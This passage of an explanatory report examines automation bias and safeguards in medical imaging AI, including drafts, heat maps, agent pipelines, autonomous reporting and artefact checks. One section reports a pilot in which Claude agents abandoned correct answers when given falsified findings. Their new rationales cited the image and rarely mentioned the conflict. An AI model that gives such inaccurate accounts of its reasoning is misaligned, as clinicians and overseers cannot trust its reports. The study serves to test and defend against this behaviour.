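These checks would have revealed a large decline in quality, but not a small one. If 5% of reports written without drafts had a serious error, a simple comparison of 400 of them with 400 written from drafts would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise to 10%, but only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 7%. The count of corrections includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. Little more than one report in a thousand was corrected, far below the rate of unacceptable misses that reviewers found in hospital radiologists' reports in Seoul.

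Huang and colleagues also did not count how often radiologists signed a draft that was wrong. Drafts that prevent some mistakes and cause others could leave average quality unchanged. The study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more on X-rays where they worked well.

The evidence that the drafts save 29 seconds per X-ray is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are safe. The saving also limits how much time any remedy for automation bias can take, because a safeguard that adds half a minute to each X-ray would use up the time the hospital introduced the drafts to save.

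### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. If the colour falls on a ruler or a hospital logo instead of the lesion, a clinician has a good reason to reject the result. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this works in practice. They gave clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see explanations with the AI's predictions and the other 231 to see only the predictions, The Hospitalist reports.

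Some of the predictions came from systematically biased models, and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise these models, according to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*. One likely reason is that a heat map shows where the supposed evidence is, but not how the model interpreted it. Colour over the lower lung could reflect pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or a model error.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether explanations of the AI's output help clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment with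 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

Non-specialists may benefit more from AI annotations because they are less sure where to look. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that physicians in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better after receiving AI annotations. Non-specialists are also less able to tell when an annotation is wrong.

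The type of explanation matters too. In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. Some explanations pointed to the relevant part of the X-ray, and others showed similar images from earlier cases. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Care to Explain?* that the type of explanation affected the physicians' performance and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were not aware of it. According to RSNA, Paul Yi, one of the study's leaders, urged developers to consider how each form of explanation affects reliance.

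A hospital can't choose a good display by asking staff which one they find useful. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although they followed far more wrong diagnoses with one of them. The harm from heat maps may be similarly hard to notice. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

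### Confidence scores and warning lights

A confidence score is meant to direct the clinician's attention, so a finding scored at 55% should get a closer look than one scored at 95%. In the Seoul study, readers were more likely to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice when the model's confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82). This association was weaker among experts.

A confidence score helps clinicians catch errors only if it falls when the model is wrong. The dermatology test and the test of degraded images showed that it often doesn't fall with misleading text or poor images. A clinician who relied on the score would check less carefully in these cases. A low score may also lead a clinician to dismiss a correct finding.

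*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial that took the confidence signal from other models instead. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in the use of AI six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating and a red, amber or green traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging assessments from three language models from different families.

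The physicians with the extra display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the planted errors lowered these physicians' scores about as much as they lowered the scores of Qazi's physicians, the display made up roughly half of the drop. The comparison is approximate because the physicians and the ChatGPT versions differed.

The researchers call the display a nudge, but its light also gives physicians the judgement of three other models, so some of the gain may come from better information rather than added caution. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so it can't separate their effects. The overall score also combines flawed and sound recommendations, so it doesn't show how often a false warning made a physician reject good advice.

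The method depends on the models making different mistakes. In this trial they had a good chance of catching the errors, because the researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's answers and nothing in the case supported them. By contrast, all three models in the pen-mark study copied a false note on a pathology slide, so three such models checking a fourth would probably turn the light green. A traffic light for image findings would need at least one checker that does not receive the writing on the image. It would also require three extra queries per case, which is a small load for text but a larger one for a CT scan that takes up thousands of tokens.

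### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

The safeguard suggested for the "0/12" slide was to have the pathologist record a reading before the software shows the model's answer. The pathologist then has to look at the whole image without knowing that answer, and can't adopt it unnoticed.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of showing clinicians an AI's analysis before they answer. They gave 70 American clinicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for the task. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered alone, pasted the case and their answers into the program, read its analysis and then revised their answers if they wished.

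| | AI first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% (75% before seeing the AI) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Six clinicians in the second group did not follow the procedure, and without them that group averaged 723 seconds, significantly longer than the group that saw the AI first. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most for treatment.

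This advantage is to be expected with a good model. The AI scored 87% by itself, so giving it more influence raises the average. The trial included no planted errors, so it measured how much answering first lowers clinicians' scores but not how well it protects them against a wrong AI answer. Even so, when clinicians saw the AI second, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%).

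There is little evidence that recording their own answer first strongly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always did this, but they abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they were right and CORA was wrong. Radiologists in the Milan mammogram experiment followed wrong categories almost as often when they had given their own rating first as when they had not.

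If clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, a hospital can tell whether they changed it to match the AI or already agreed. The hospital could then count how often clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and require a second reader whenever a clinician changes a diagnosis to match the AI.

The order can also affect the model's output. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When clinicians had pasted in their own answers, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the clinician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. A clinician's opinion, like a pen note, can outweigh the rest of the input. The software should therefore run the model before giving it the clinician's reading, and hide the result until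 the clinician has finished.

This order removes much of the benefit of draft reports, because a radiologist who has to write a full report before seeing the draft saves no time. The radiologist could instead record only the main findings, perhaps in one line, before opening the draft, but none of these trials tested that compromise.

### Running the AI after the report is signed

The strictest separation is to withhold the AI's output until the radiologist has signed the report, so that it can't bias the first reading. The software then checks the image for findings that the report doesn't mention.

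Topff and colleagues tested a commercial system of this kind on 25,104 chest X-rays from two hospitals, as described in the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*. One part of the software analysed each image and another extracted the findings from its report. Reviewers confirmed that clinically relevant findings had been missed in about 25 of the X-rays (0.1%). Most were lung nodules, collapsed lungs and areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces.

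The software also flagged many differences that turned out not to matter, and an outside radiologist had to review them. If it had flagged 2% of the reports (an invented figure), the radiologist would have checked about 500 to find 25 misses, or 20 reports for each miss. A hospital can reduce this work by raising the threshold for a flag, but it will then find fewer misses. The 0.1% rate also excludes any findings that both the original radiologist and the software missed.

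Waiting until the report is signed can be dangerous when a patient needs immediate treatment. Huang and colleagues also used their drafting model to search 97,651 X-rays for unexpected collapsed lungs. It flagged 24 of the 33 that met their criteria for an urgent warning. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists alerted the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large collapsed lung had gone home from the emergency department because the preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

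Those flags ran silently in the background, so the study didn't test how seeing them would affect radiologists. A hospital could show early warnings for a few emergencies and hold all other AI output until the radiologist has signed the report. It would still lose the time that AI drafts save, and when the AI is right and the radiologist is wrong, the error would be corrected only after a second review.

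It is important that a vision-language model analyze the image and the report separately. If a hospital gave the model an X-ray and its signed report together and asked whether they agreed, the model could base its answer on the report. GPT-5 usually followed the text when it received an X-ray and a text that contradicted each other. A model that did the same here would approve many of the reports it was supposed to question.

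## What happens when a model's output goes to another program before a clinician sees it?

If one model drafts a report and another later checks it, an error can pass through two programs with only one clinician in between. Hospitals are starting to connect programs this way. A program that receives only a flag or a sentence from the previous one can't distinguish a result based on a tumour from one based on a pen note.

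### A queue, a report drafter and an agent

In a triage queue, a model analyses each scan as it arrives, and a worklist program moves scans with urgent findings to the top. SimonMed, an American chain of more than 180 imaging centres, announced in December 2026 that it was extending such a system to all its CT sites. The software, from a2z Radiology AI, looks for 26 findings on scans of the abdomen and pelvis.

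Radiologists still read every scan, so a wrong position in the queue mainly causes delay. Suppose each of the 26 checks wrongly flags 1% of normal scans (an invented figure), independently of the others. About 23% of normal scans (1 − 0.99²⁶) would then move up the list, and an emergency that the model had missed would wait behind them. Shortcuts could make the order worse, because a model that recognises collapsed lungs mainly by the chest drain used to treat them would put treated patients ahead of untreated ones.

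A report drafter such as Harrison.Rad 1.5 can use old reports as well as the new image. The program finds them in the patient's record and adds their text to the prompt. At Northwestern Medicine, whose drafting model Huang and colleagues studied, the chief of emergency radiology needs about 45 seconds to review a draft, while writing a report took at least 75, according to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*. A 45-second review leaves little time to trace a sentence from an old report back to its source.

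An agent is a language model that can run other programs, called tools. It writes a request, such as "measure the nodule", and the software runs the matching tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then requests another tool or gives its answer. Researchers have built such agents for chest X-rays (MedRAX) and chest CT (RadAgent). *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) describes a commercial platform that combines image analysis, language models and agents to read scans, records and reports together and help arrange follow-up. Qure.ai says clinicians oversee every step.

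### How one wrong sentence returns as confirmation

An invented case shows how an error could travel through all three. A man with a cough has a chest X-ray, and a clerk pastes a sentence from another patient's record into the request: "Known benign scar in the left upper lung." The X-ray shows a small spot there, but it is an early cancer. The drafting model repeats the sentence as a finding. The radiologist sees a spot where the draft mentions a scar, and signs the report.

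Eight months later the man has another X-ray. The triage model flags nothing urgent, so the image goes to the bottom of the queue. The drafting program retrieves the earlier signed report and writes "a benign scar, unchanged" in the new draft. The spot has grown, but no software has compared the two images, and a radiologist signs this report too.

The man's doctor then asks an agent whether he needs a CT scan. The agent searches the record and finds two signed reports. It also calls an image-analysis tool, which receives those reports along with the X-ray and returns "scar". The agent's answer cites three sources, all of which repeat the clerk's mistake.

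Experiments support each step in this chain, but they can't show how often the whole chain occurs. In a test by Lee and colleagues, misleading earlier reports made the models change most of their correct answers, and clinicians often accept wrong AI findings.

The first signature makes the mistake much harder to find, because it turns an unchecked remark in the request into a radiologist's finding, with nothing to indicate where it came from. Opening the old image beside the new one would reveal the growth, but rereading the old report would only repeat the error. Software could also store the origin of each statement, which would show that the agent's three sources share one origin.

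### What agreement between two readers is worth

Two readers who agree are more likely to be right than one reader alone, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each reader answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability *e*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if they always coincide). The probability that both are wrong is

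*e*² + *ρ* *e*(1 − *e*).

The table applies this to 1,000 invented cases in which each reader is wrong 10% of the time.

| Errors | Both right | Readers disagree | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*ρ* = 0) | 810 | 180 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Partly shared (*ρ* = 0.5) | 855 | 90 | 55 | 6.0% |
| Both readers copy the same label (*ρ* = 1) | 900 | 0 | 100 | 10% |

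A second reader who copies the same label adds nothing, because the agreed answer is as likely to be wrong as a single reader's. Copying also removes disagreements, which in European breast screening usually send a mammogram for further review, according to RT Medical. In the last row of the table, no case would get that review, even though ten times as many shared errors would get through as in the first row.

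Software can be a useful second reader if it misses different cancers from the radiologist. In a June announcement, the Berlin company Vara (2026) listed European approval for a product that acts as an independent second reader. Such a product keeps its value only if its result doesn't depend on notes the radiologist has also read.

Two programs that use the same underlying model can make the same errors even if neither passes a label to the other. Aidoc (2026) is developing First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, on the same architecture as its triage software for abdominal CT. The products analyse different examinations, so they can't make the same mistake on the same scan. But if a hospital used one model both to sort scans and to draft reports on them, a finding the model missed would be absent from both the flags and the draft. The radiologist might then treat the missing flag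 and the normal draft as two independent signs that the scan is normal.

### A false finding after a right answer

An agent may also analyse an image correctly and then drop its answer when another source contradicts it. Roy, Rashid and Mia (*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with four Claude models and 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, drawn at random from a public collection.

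Each agent first answered from the image alone. The researchers then introduced a finding that was the opposite of the truth, and the agent answered again. In one version, the false finding came as structured data from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call. In the other, it appeared in the conversation as a quotation from a radiologist. The agents received no warning that the finding might be false. The researchers counted only questions that an agent had first answered correctly, so every change was a commission error in the strict sense.

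| Model | Accuracy from the image alone | Correct answers abandoned, false finding from tool | Correct answers abandoned, false finding quoted from a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The developer ranks Opus 5 in the strongest tier of the four. It abandoned one in 13 of its correct answers when the tool supplied the false finding, but ten in 13 when the finding came as a quotation. The difference was statistically significant for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The researchers had expected no difference, as in the earlier experiment that gave physicians wrong advice under either label.

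Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned a correct or a false finding, so it resisted false findings mostly by disregarding the tool. This also meant that it gained little from correct findings, which could have improved its 72% accuracy. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases. It abandoned its answer in three of the other eight.

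Following the radiologist could be reasonable. If radiologists' statements are right 95% of the time (an invented figure), the formula for unequal sources gives Opus 5's own reading a 12% chance of being correct when the two disagree. But a careful reader who changed an answer for this reason would say so, and the agents almost never did. Another model classified the rationales given when agents abandoned their answers. In ten of 11 combinations of model and condition, no rationale mentioned a conflict with the claim, and in the eleventh, two of 13 did.

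Instead, between two thirds and all of these rationales, depending on the combination, cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally domed, with no sign of overinflated lungs. After the quotation, it reported overinflated lungs and the loss of the dome shape, in agreement with the radiologist. A clinician who received only the second rationale would probably take it for an independent reading that confirmed the first. (No human checked the classification, and the answer form did not ask about conflicts.)

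Telling the agents to verify automated findings against the image helped somewhat. When the tool gave false findings, the number of abandoned answers fell from 15 to 9 for Haiku 4.5, from 6 to 3 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3 to 0 for Sonnet 5, while Opus 5 stayed at 1. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rationales still mentioned no conflicts, and all of them now cited the image. The researchers did not test the instruction with the quotations, which had misled the agents more.

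Roy and colleagues call the study a pilot and had planned to continue to 251 questions. All four models came from one company, and the researchers created the false findings by reversing correct answers instead of using a real tool's mistakes. The comparison also changed both the named source of the claim and the way the agents received it. The agents may have given more weight to a human expert, discounted anything from a tool, or agreed with whatever appeared in the user's message. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose two tests, one that puts a machine's finding in the user's text and one in which a tool retrieves a radiologist's finding.

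The case of the man with the supposed scar fits the second combination, because the agent finds a radiologist's signed report by searching the record. The pilot therefore can't show whether such a report would overturn a correct answer as often as the quotation did or as rarely as the tool did. But Roy and colleagues warn that a test that falsifies only tool outputs may make agents look more resistant than they are in practice.

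### Systems that report without a clinician

Some imaging programs can already send out a result that no clinician has checked. Those with authorisation by late 2026 include the following.

| System | Examination | What it may do alone | What happens to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore (US, 2018) | Retinal photographs of adults with diabetes | Recommend referral, or another test in 12 months | It gives no screening result if the photographs are too poor. |
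| AEYE-DS (US) | The same, with one photograph per eye | Write the result into the patient's record | Ophthalmology receives an automatic alert if it detects disease. |
| ChestLink (EU, 2022) | Chest X-rays | Issue final reports on X-rays it rates as normal with high confidence | A hospital radiologist reports them. |
| Vara (EU, September 2026) | Mammograms from organised screening | Report clearly normal examinations | At least one radiologist reads them. |

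Each of these programs handles one kind of examination and chooses among a few results. Their permission doesn't extend to general vision-language models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Aidoc's First Read a breakthrough designation, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same for another report drafter. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't clear the product for sale. Aidoc says clinicians will keep final approval of the reports.

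*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" retinal screening software decides who needs a specialist but doesn't make the final diagnosis. In a trial with 900 patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If, hypothetically, 200 of 1,000 people screened had disease that needed referral, the software would miss about 26 of them and unnecessarily refer about 74 of the other 800. An eye specialist would catch the unnecessary referrals, but the 26 people with missed disease would be told to come back in a year.

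AEYE Health (2026) describes a workflow with little human involvement. A nurse or assistant takes the photographs, and the result appears in the record within seconds. Ophthalmology receives an alert only if the result is positive, so it receives none for a missed case.

ChestLink leaves an X-ray to the radiologist at the slightest suspicion of disease, according to *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* by Oxipit, ChestLink's original maker. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then has staff monitor its preliminary reports, and only then lets it report alone. Oxipit estimates that it could handle up to 30% of the daily X-ray workload in some settings. The company lists one limitation of such software as considering only the X-ray and not the patient's history. But software that doesn't see the history also can't be misled by a false sentence in an old report, which would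 have helped the man with the supposed scar.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that Vara's certificate covers women in organised screening, not patients with symptoms. According to MedTech Dive, the company's main study compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading in more than 460,000 women. The software classed 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still reviewed them, so the study did not test what happens when no radiologist reviews them. RT Medical reports that no peer-reviewed study has yet evaluated the autonomous mode in live use. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt it immediately.

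Removing the clinician also removes a source of feedback, a drawback that *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes for retinal screening. If a radiologist reads every image, a hospital can count how often the software's result differs from the radiologist's. Vara instead uses a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if a value moves outside set limits.

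A moderate decline in the software's performance would take a long time to detect from cancer counts alone. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000, the rate in the AI group of Vara's study. It would expect about 13 cancers a month, give or take about four by chance. If the software began to miss one in ten, the cumulative shortfall would take about two and a half years to reach twice the chance variation in the total count. Daily signals such as a change of scanner could trigger the switch much sooner, but only if the fault also affects something the system monitors.

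## Which technical checks keep misleading marks and poor images from shaping the output?

Software can check an image before the model receives it and check the model's answer before a clinician sees it. Developers can also try to train the model to rely more on the image. Each safeguard catches some errors and causes others.

### Keeping an unmarked original

The surest way to keep a pen note from influencing a model is to scan the slide before anyone writes on it. A large private laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, scans its slides before assigning them to a pathologist. In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) found no pen marks on any of the 544 biopsy slides from one day there. For scans and ultrasound pictures, software can store arrows and measurements in a separate layer, so the clinician sees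 the marks but the model receives the image without them.

This doesn't help with old slides, pictures from other clinics, or a ruler lying beside the mole. In those cases, software has to find and cover the marks.

### Finding and covering text

Most tools that find text in medical images were built to protect privacy. Typically, one program draws boxes around the text, a second reads it, and a third decides whether it identifies the patient. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues, 2025) compared three models in the third role. On images with up to 40 pieces of text each, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the identifiers, and 1.9% of the items it reported were false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, found 85.8% of the identifiers, and 28% of the items it reported were false alarms.

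These scores are weak evidence that the tools protect against misleading labels, because the tools look for names and dates. A tool that did this perfectly would still leave the word "malignant" on the image. The program in *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) deletes text only if it resembles sensitive information from the image file's header. A hospital could have the third program look for diagnoses instead, but it would need to test that use separately and include handwriting, because the text in Truong's test images was printed.

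*From Redaction to Restoration* (Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that covers all text in an image, so it doesn't have to decide which text to cover. On images with artificial printed text, it covered 93.9% of the text (recall), and 85.4% of the area it covered was text (precision). The program saves the words in a separate file and fills the gaps with plausible image content, partly because a model could learn to use black boxes as a shortcut.

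Another model could still tell X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound apart almost perfectly using the filled images. That task is so easy that the result doesn't show whether a small lesion near the text would be preserved. Kline and colleagues warn that the filling may alter clinically meaningful detail. Unlike invented tissue, which looks real, a plain box at least shows the clinician that something is missing.

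Covering every mark also removes the ones the model needs. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) shows an image on which a program mistook "SEMI-UPRIGHT" for personal information and covered it. On a chest X-ray, the patient's position matters because it affects where fluid and air collect. In another example, a program altered the anatomy in the image. The challenge included too few images with text to show how often such errors happen.

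There is even less evidence on what happens when software removes a side marker or a ruler. A CT scan's file normally records the scale, but in a photograph the ruler may be the only indication of scale.

A system can copy the side, position and scale from the text removed from an image into fixed fields that accept only a few permitted values. Adding all the removed text to the prompt would defeat the purpose of removing it, because false text misled models when it appeared in the question or the file's metadata as well as on the image.

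### Cropping to the tissue

On a pathology slide, cropping to the tissue removes everything written on bare glass without having to read it. Lucassen, Blokx and Veta (2024), in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, trained a network to outline tissue and pen marks. They measured the overlap with hand-drawn outlines by the Dice score,

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of first outline + area of second outline),

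which is 1 for a perfect match. The network scored 0.981 for tissue and 0.912 for pen marks, though only eight test slides had pen marks. It also reported pen marks on eight of the 32 slides without any. Five of these errors were tiny, but in the other three the network had mistaken a large dust particle, a printed symbol and a thick layer of skin for ink.

Ink on the tissue itself is harder to remove. *Fully Automatic Content-Aware Tiling Pipeline for Pathology Whole Slide Images* (2024) divides the slide into small squares, discards those that are almost entirely covered in ink and uses a neural network to remove the ink from the others. But pathologists often draw along the edge of a tumour, so the discarded squares may contain important tissue.

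Digitally removing marker ink from a slide image can recover some of the tissue underneath. In *Restoration of marker occluded hematoxylin and eosin stained whole slide histology images* (2019), software counted 215,444 cell nuclei in one slide before cleaning and 310,112 afterwards. An expert could not tell 70% of the cleaned patches from tissue that had never been marked. But a network that generates realistic tissue may put nuclei where there were none, so these results don't prove the patches are accurate.

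Cropping can also hide a bad scan. Simple tissue detectors rely on colour, brightness and sharp edges. Blur can weaken all three, so the software may classify blurred tissue as empty glass and crop it out. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, found that cropping this way removed 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus, but only 2.6% of the area marked as air bubbles. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. The software should therefore check for blur before it crops the image.

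### A quality check that can refuse an image

A separate program can measure image quality and stop an unreadable image before the model answers. The best-known program of this kind in pathology is the open-source software described in *GrandQC*. It outlines artefact-free tissue with a Dice score of 0.919 to 0.938, depending on magnification.

On the 544 slides from Coimbra, GrandQC took a median of 24 seconds per slide. It reported pen marks on 83.5% of the slides, although none of them had any. Most of these false detections were tiny. When Borrecho and colleagues ignored detections that covered less than 1% of the tissue, the software correctly classed 89.3% of the slides as free of pen marks. In some of the others, it had apparently mistaken burnt tissue edges or surgical ink for pen.

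The software found artefacts on more than 10% of the tissue in 67 slides (12.3%), which the researchers classed as severe, but they report that only one slide needed a new scan. Rejecting every severe slide would therefore have created a lot of extra work. However, a check that accepts any slide a pathologist can read may be too lenient for a model. Borrecho and colleagues cite an experiment in which moderate blur, still tolerable to a pathologist, made an algorithm classify 4.95% of tumours as benign.

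*Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that detecting an artefact and deciding what to do about it are separate problems. A pathologist judged 100 small sections of slides, called 43 usable and 45 unusable, and was unsure about the other 12. The researchers then applied a strict rule that kept a section only if artefacts covered no more than 1% of it and tissue covered more than half.

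| Source of the artefact measurements | Usable sections discarded | Unusable sections kept | Agreement with the pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn outlines | 22 of 43 | 1 of 45 | 73.9% |
| The researchers' own software | 18 of 43 | 5 of 45 | 73.9% |

Agreement is the same in both rows, but the second version would pass five times as many unusable sections to the model. With the hand-drawn outlines, nearly all the wrongly discarded sections had artefacts on 5% to 10% of their area, so a looser threshold would have kept them. The study used only one pathologist, which isn't enough to establish the right threshold.

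Parreño Centeno and colleagues also tested how discarding parts of a slide affects diagnosis. They used networks that classify lymph nodes as healthy or cancerous from 4,000 small patches per slide. Choosing patches at random gave an AUC of 0.758, and discarding patches that were mostly background raised it to 0.839. Discarding patches with artefacts did not help, and the strictest artefact rule lowered the AUC by 0.047.

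In one slide with cancer, mostly empty patches made up 19.5% of the input but received 94.9% of the network's attention. When the researchers removed them, the network's estimated probability of cancer fell from 96% to 15%, and it missed the cancer. Its first diagnosis was correct, but possibly for the wrong reason. Some of the patches may have contained a scanner mark, but the researchers removed all the mostly empty ones together, so the cause of the drop isn't clear. A hospital that adds cropping to an existing model therefore needs to test the two together, because the model may have relied on what the cropping removes.

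### Training a model to depend on the image

No filter catches every mark, so it would help if the model itself gave more weight to the image. Telling models to ignore labels made little difference in the pen-mark study, and switching off the heads that read text also makes a model worse at reading useful marks. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, changed what the model is rewarded for in training. They applied their method, CORAL, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in four steps:

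1. For each training question, software searches for a "hard negative", an image that looks very similar but has a different recorded answer.
2. The model answers the question with the real image and again with the hard negative.
3. The model earns 1 point if its answer to the real image is correct, and half a point if its two answers differ.
4. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

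Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lung, and the real image does but the hard negative doesn't. A model that answers "yes" for both images earns 1 point, and one that answers "yes" for the real image and "no" for the hard negative earns 1.5. A model that answers "no" and then "yes" gets both wrong but still earns half a point, because the bonus is for any change in the answer.

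The pairs may also be flawed, because the published rule requires the two images to have different recorded answers but does not require those answers to be to the same question. Some pairs have the maximum similarity score, so they may be the same picture with two different questions. Training on such pairs would reward the model for changing an answer that should have stayed the same.

The researchers tested the resulting model on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. The table compares it with the original model and with a version that was rewarded only for correct answers when trained on image questions.

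| | Original model | Rewarded for correct answers only | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with the image scrambled | 43.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Same answer to real and scrambled image | 51.8% | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Wrong with the real image, right with it scrambled | 14.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |

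CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). Some of the training material came from three of the four benchmarks, and the largest gain, 15 points, was on one of those three.

It is much less clear that CORAL relies more on the image. Its answer stayed the same more often when the image was scrambled, which Zafar and colleagues acknowledge as an unfavourable result. The drop from 14% to 6% in the last row may partly reflect this, since only answers that change can fall into that category. The table also implies that the share of questions CORAL got right with the real image and wrong with the scrambled one fell from about 27% to 22%.

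The gap between real and scrambled images widened from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the increase could be due to chance. CORAL is a reasonable idea and produced a better model on these questions, but it doesn't yet justify leaving out the other safeguards.

### Checking the answer against the image

Once the model has answered, the simplest check is to cover the mark and ask again. If the answer changes, the software withholds it and alerts the clinician. This takes one extra query, but it produces false alarms because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, as they did in the dermatology test. The software should ask several times with and without the mark. It could also cover an empty area of the same size to check whether the covering box itself changes the answer.

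This check works only if the software has found the mark. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLEAR, a method that starts from the model's answer instead. CLEAR splits the answer into short statements, such as "the heart is enlarged". A second model finds the part of the image relevant to each statement. The software then blurs that part and sends the image back to the first model with the same request. If the new answer still includes the statement about the heart, the first model may not have been relying on the heart's appearance. CLEAR gives each statement a risk score based on this comparison and on how well the statement matches the image before and after blurring.

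On reports that MedGemma wrote for chest X-rays, CLEAR ranked an unsupported statement above a supported one 79.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best earlier method. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 90.2%, compared with 85.1%. Two language models had labelled the statements by comparing them with reference answers, so some labels may be wrong. But the ranking result was similar (80.1% for reports) on a smaller set of statements that clinicians had checked.

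Statements that something is normal or absent accounted for 79.6% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87.4% of the unsupported statements it missed. This may partly be because such statements are common in reports, but they are also hard to test by blurring. "No fluid around the lungs" remains a likely answer whether or not the software blurs the lungs. CLEAR also can't detect a finding the report leaves out. It is therefore weakest on false reassurance, the error a clinician is least likely to notice.

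Zou and colleagues did not test CLEAR on misleading labels. CLEAR might catch a claim copied from a pen note if the software blurred the tissue and the claim stayed the same. But if the second model selected the note as the relevant area, blurring it would make the claim disappear, and CLEAR could count the claim as supported by the image.

A system could also run the model once with only the image and once with only the text, and pass the case to a clinician instead of answering if the two results differ. The number of cases passed on depends on how well the model reads each source. In the chest X-ray experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the X-ray and 83% from the text. If the errors are independent, the two answers would differ in about 39% of cases, too many for most departments. When the answers agreed, they would be right 91% of the time. With 93%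 accuracy from the image and 98% from the text, only 9% of cases would go to a clinician.

### One set of cases in six versions

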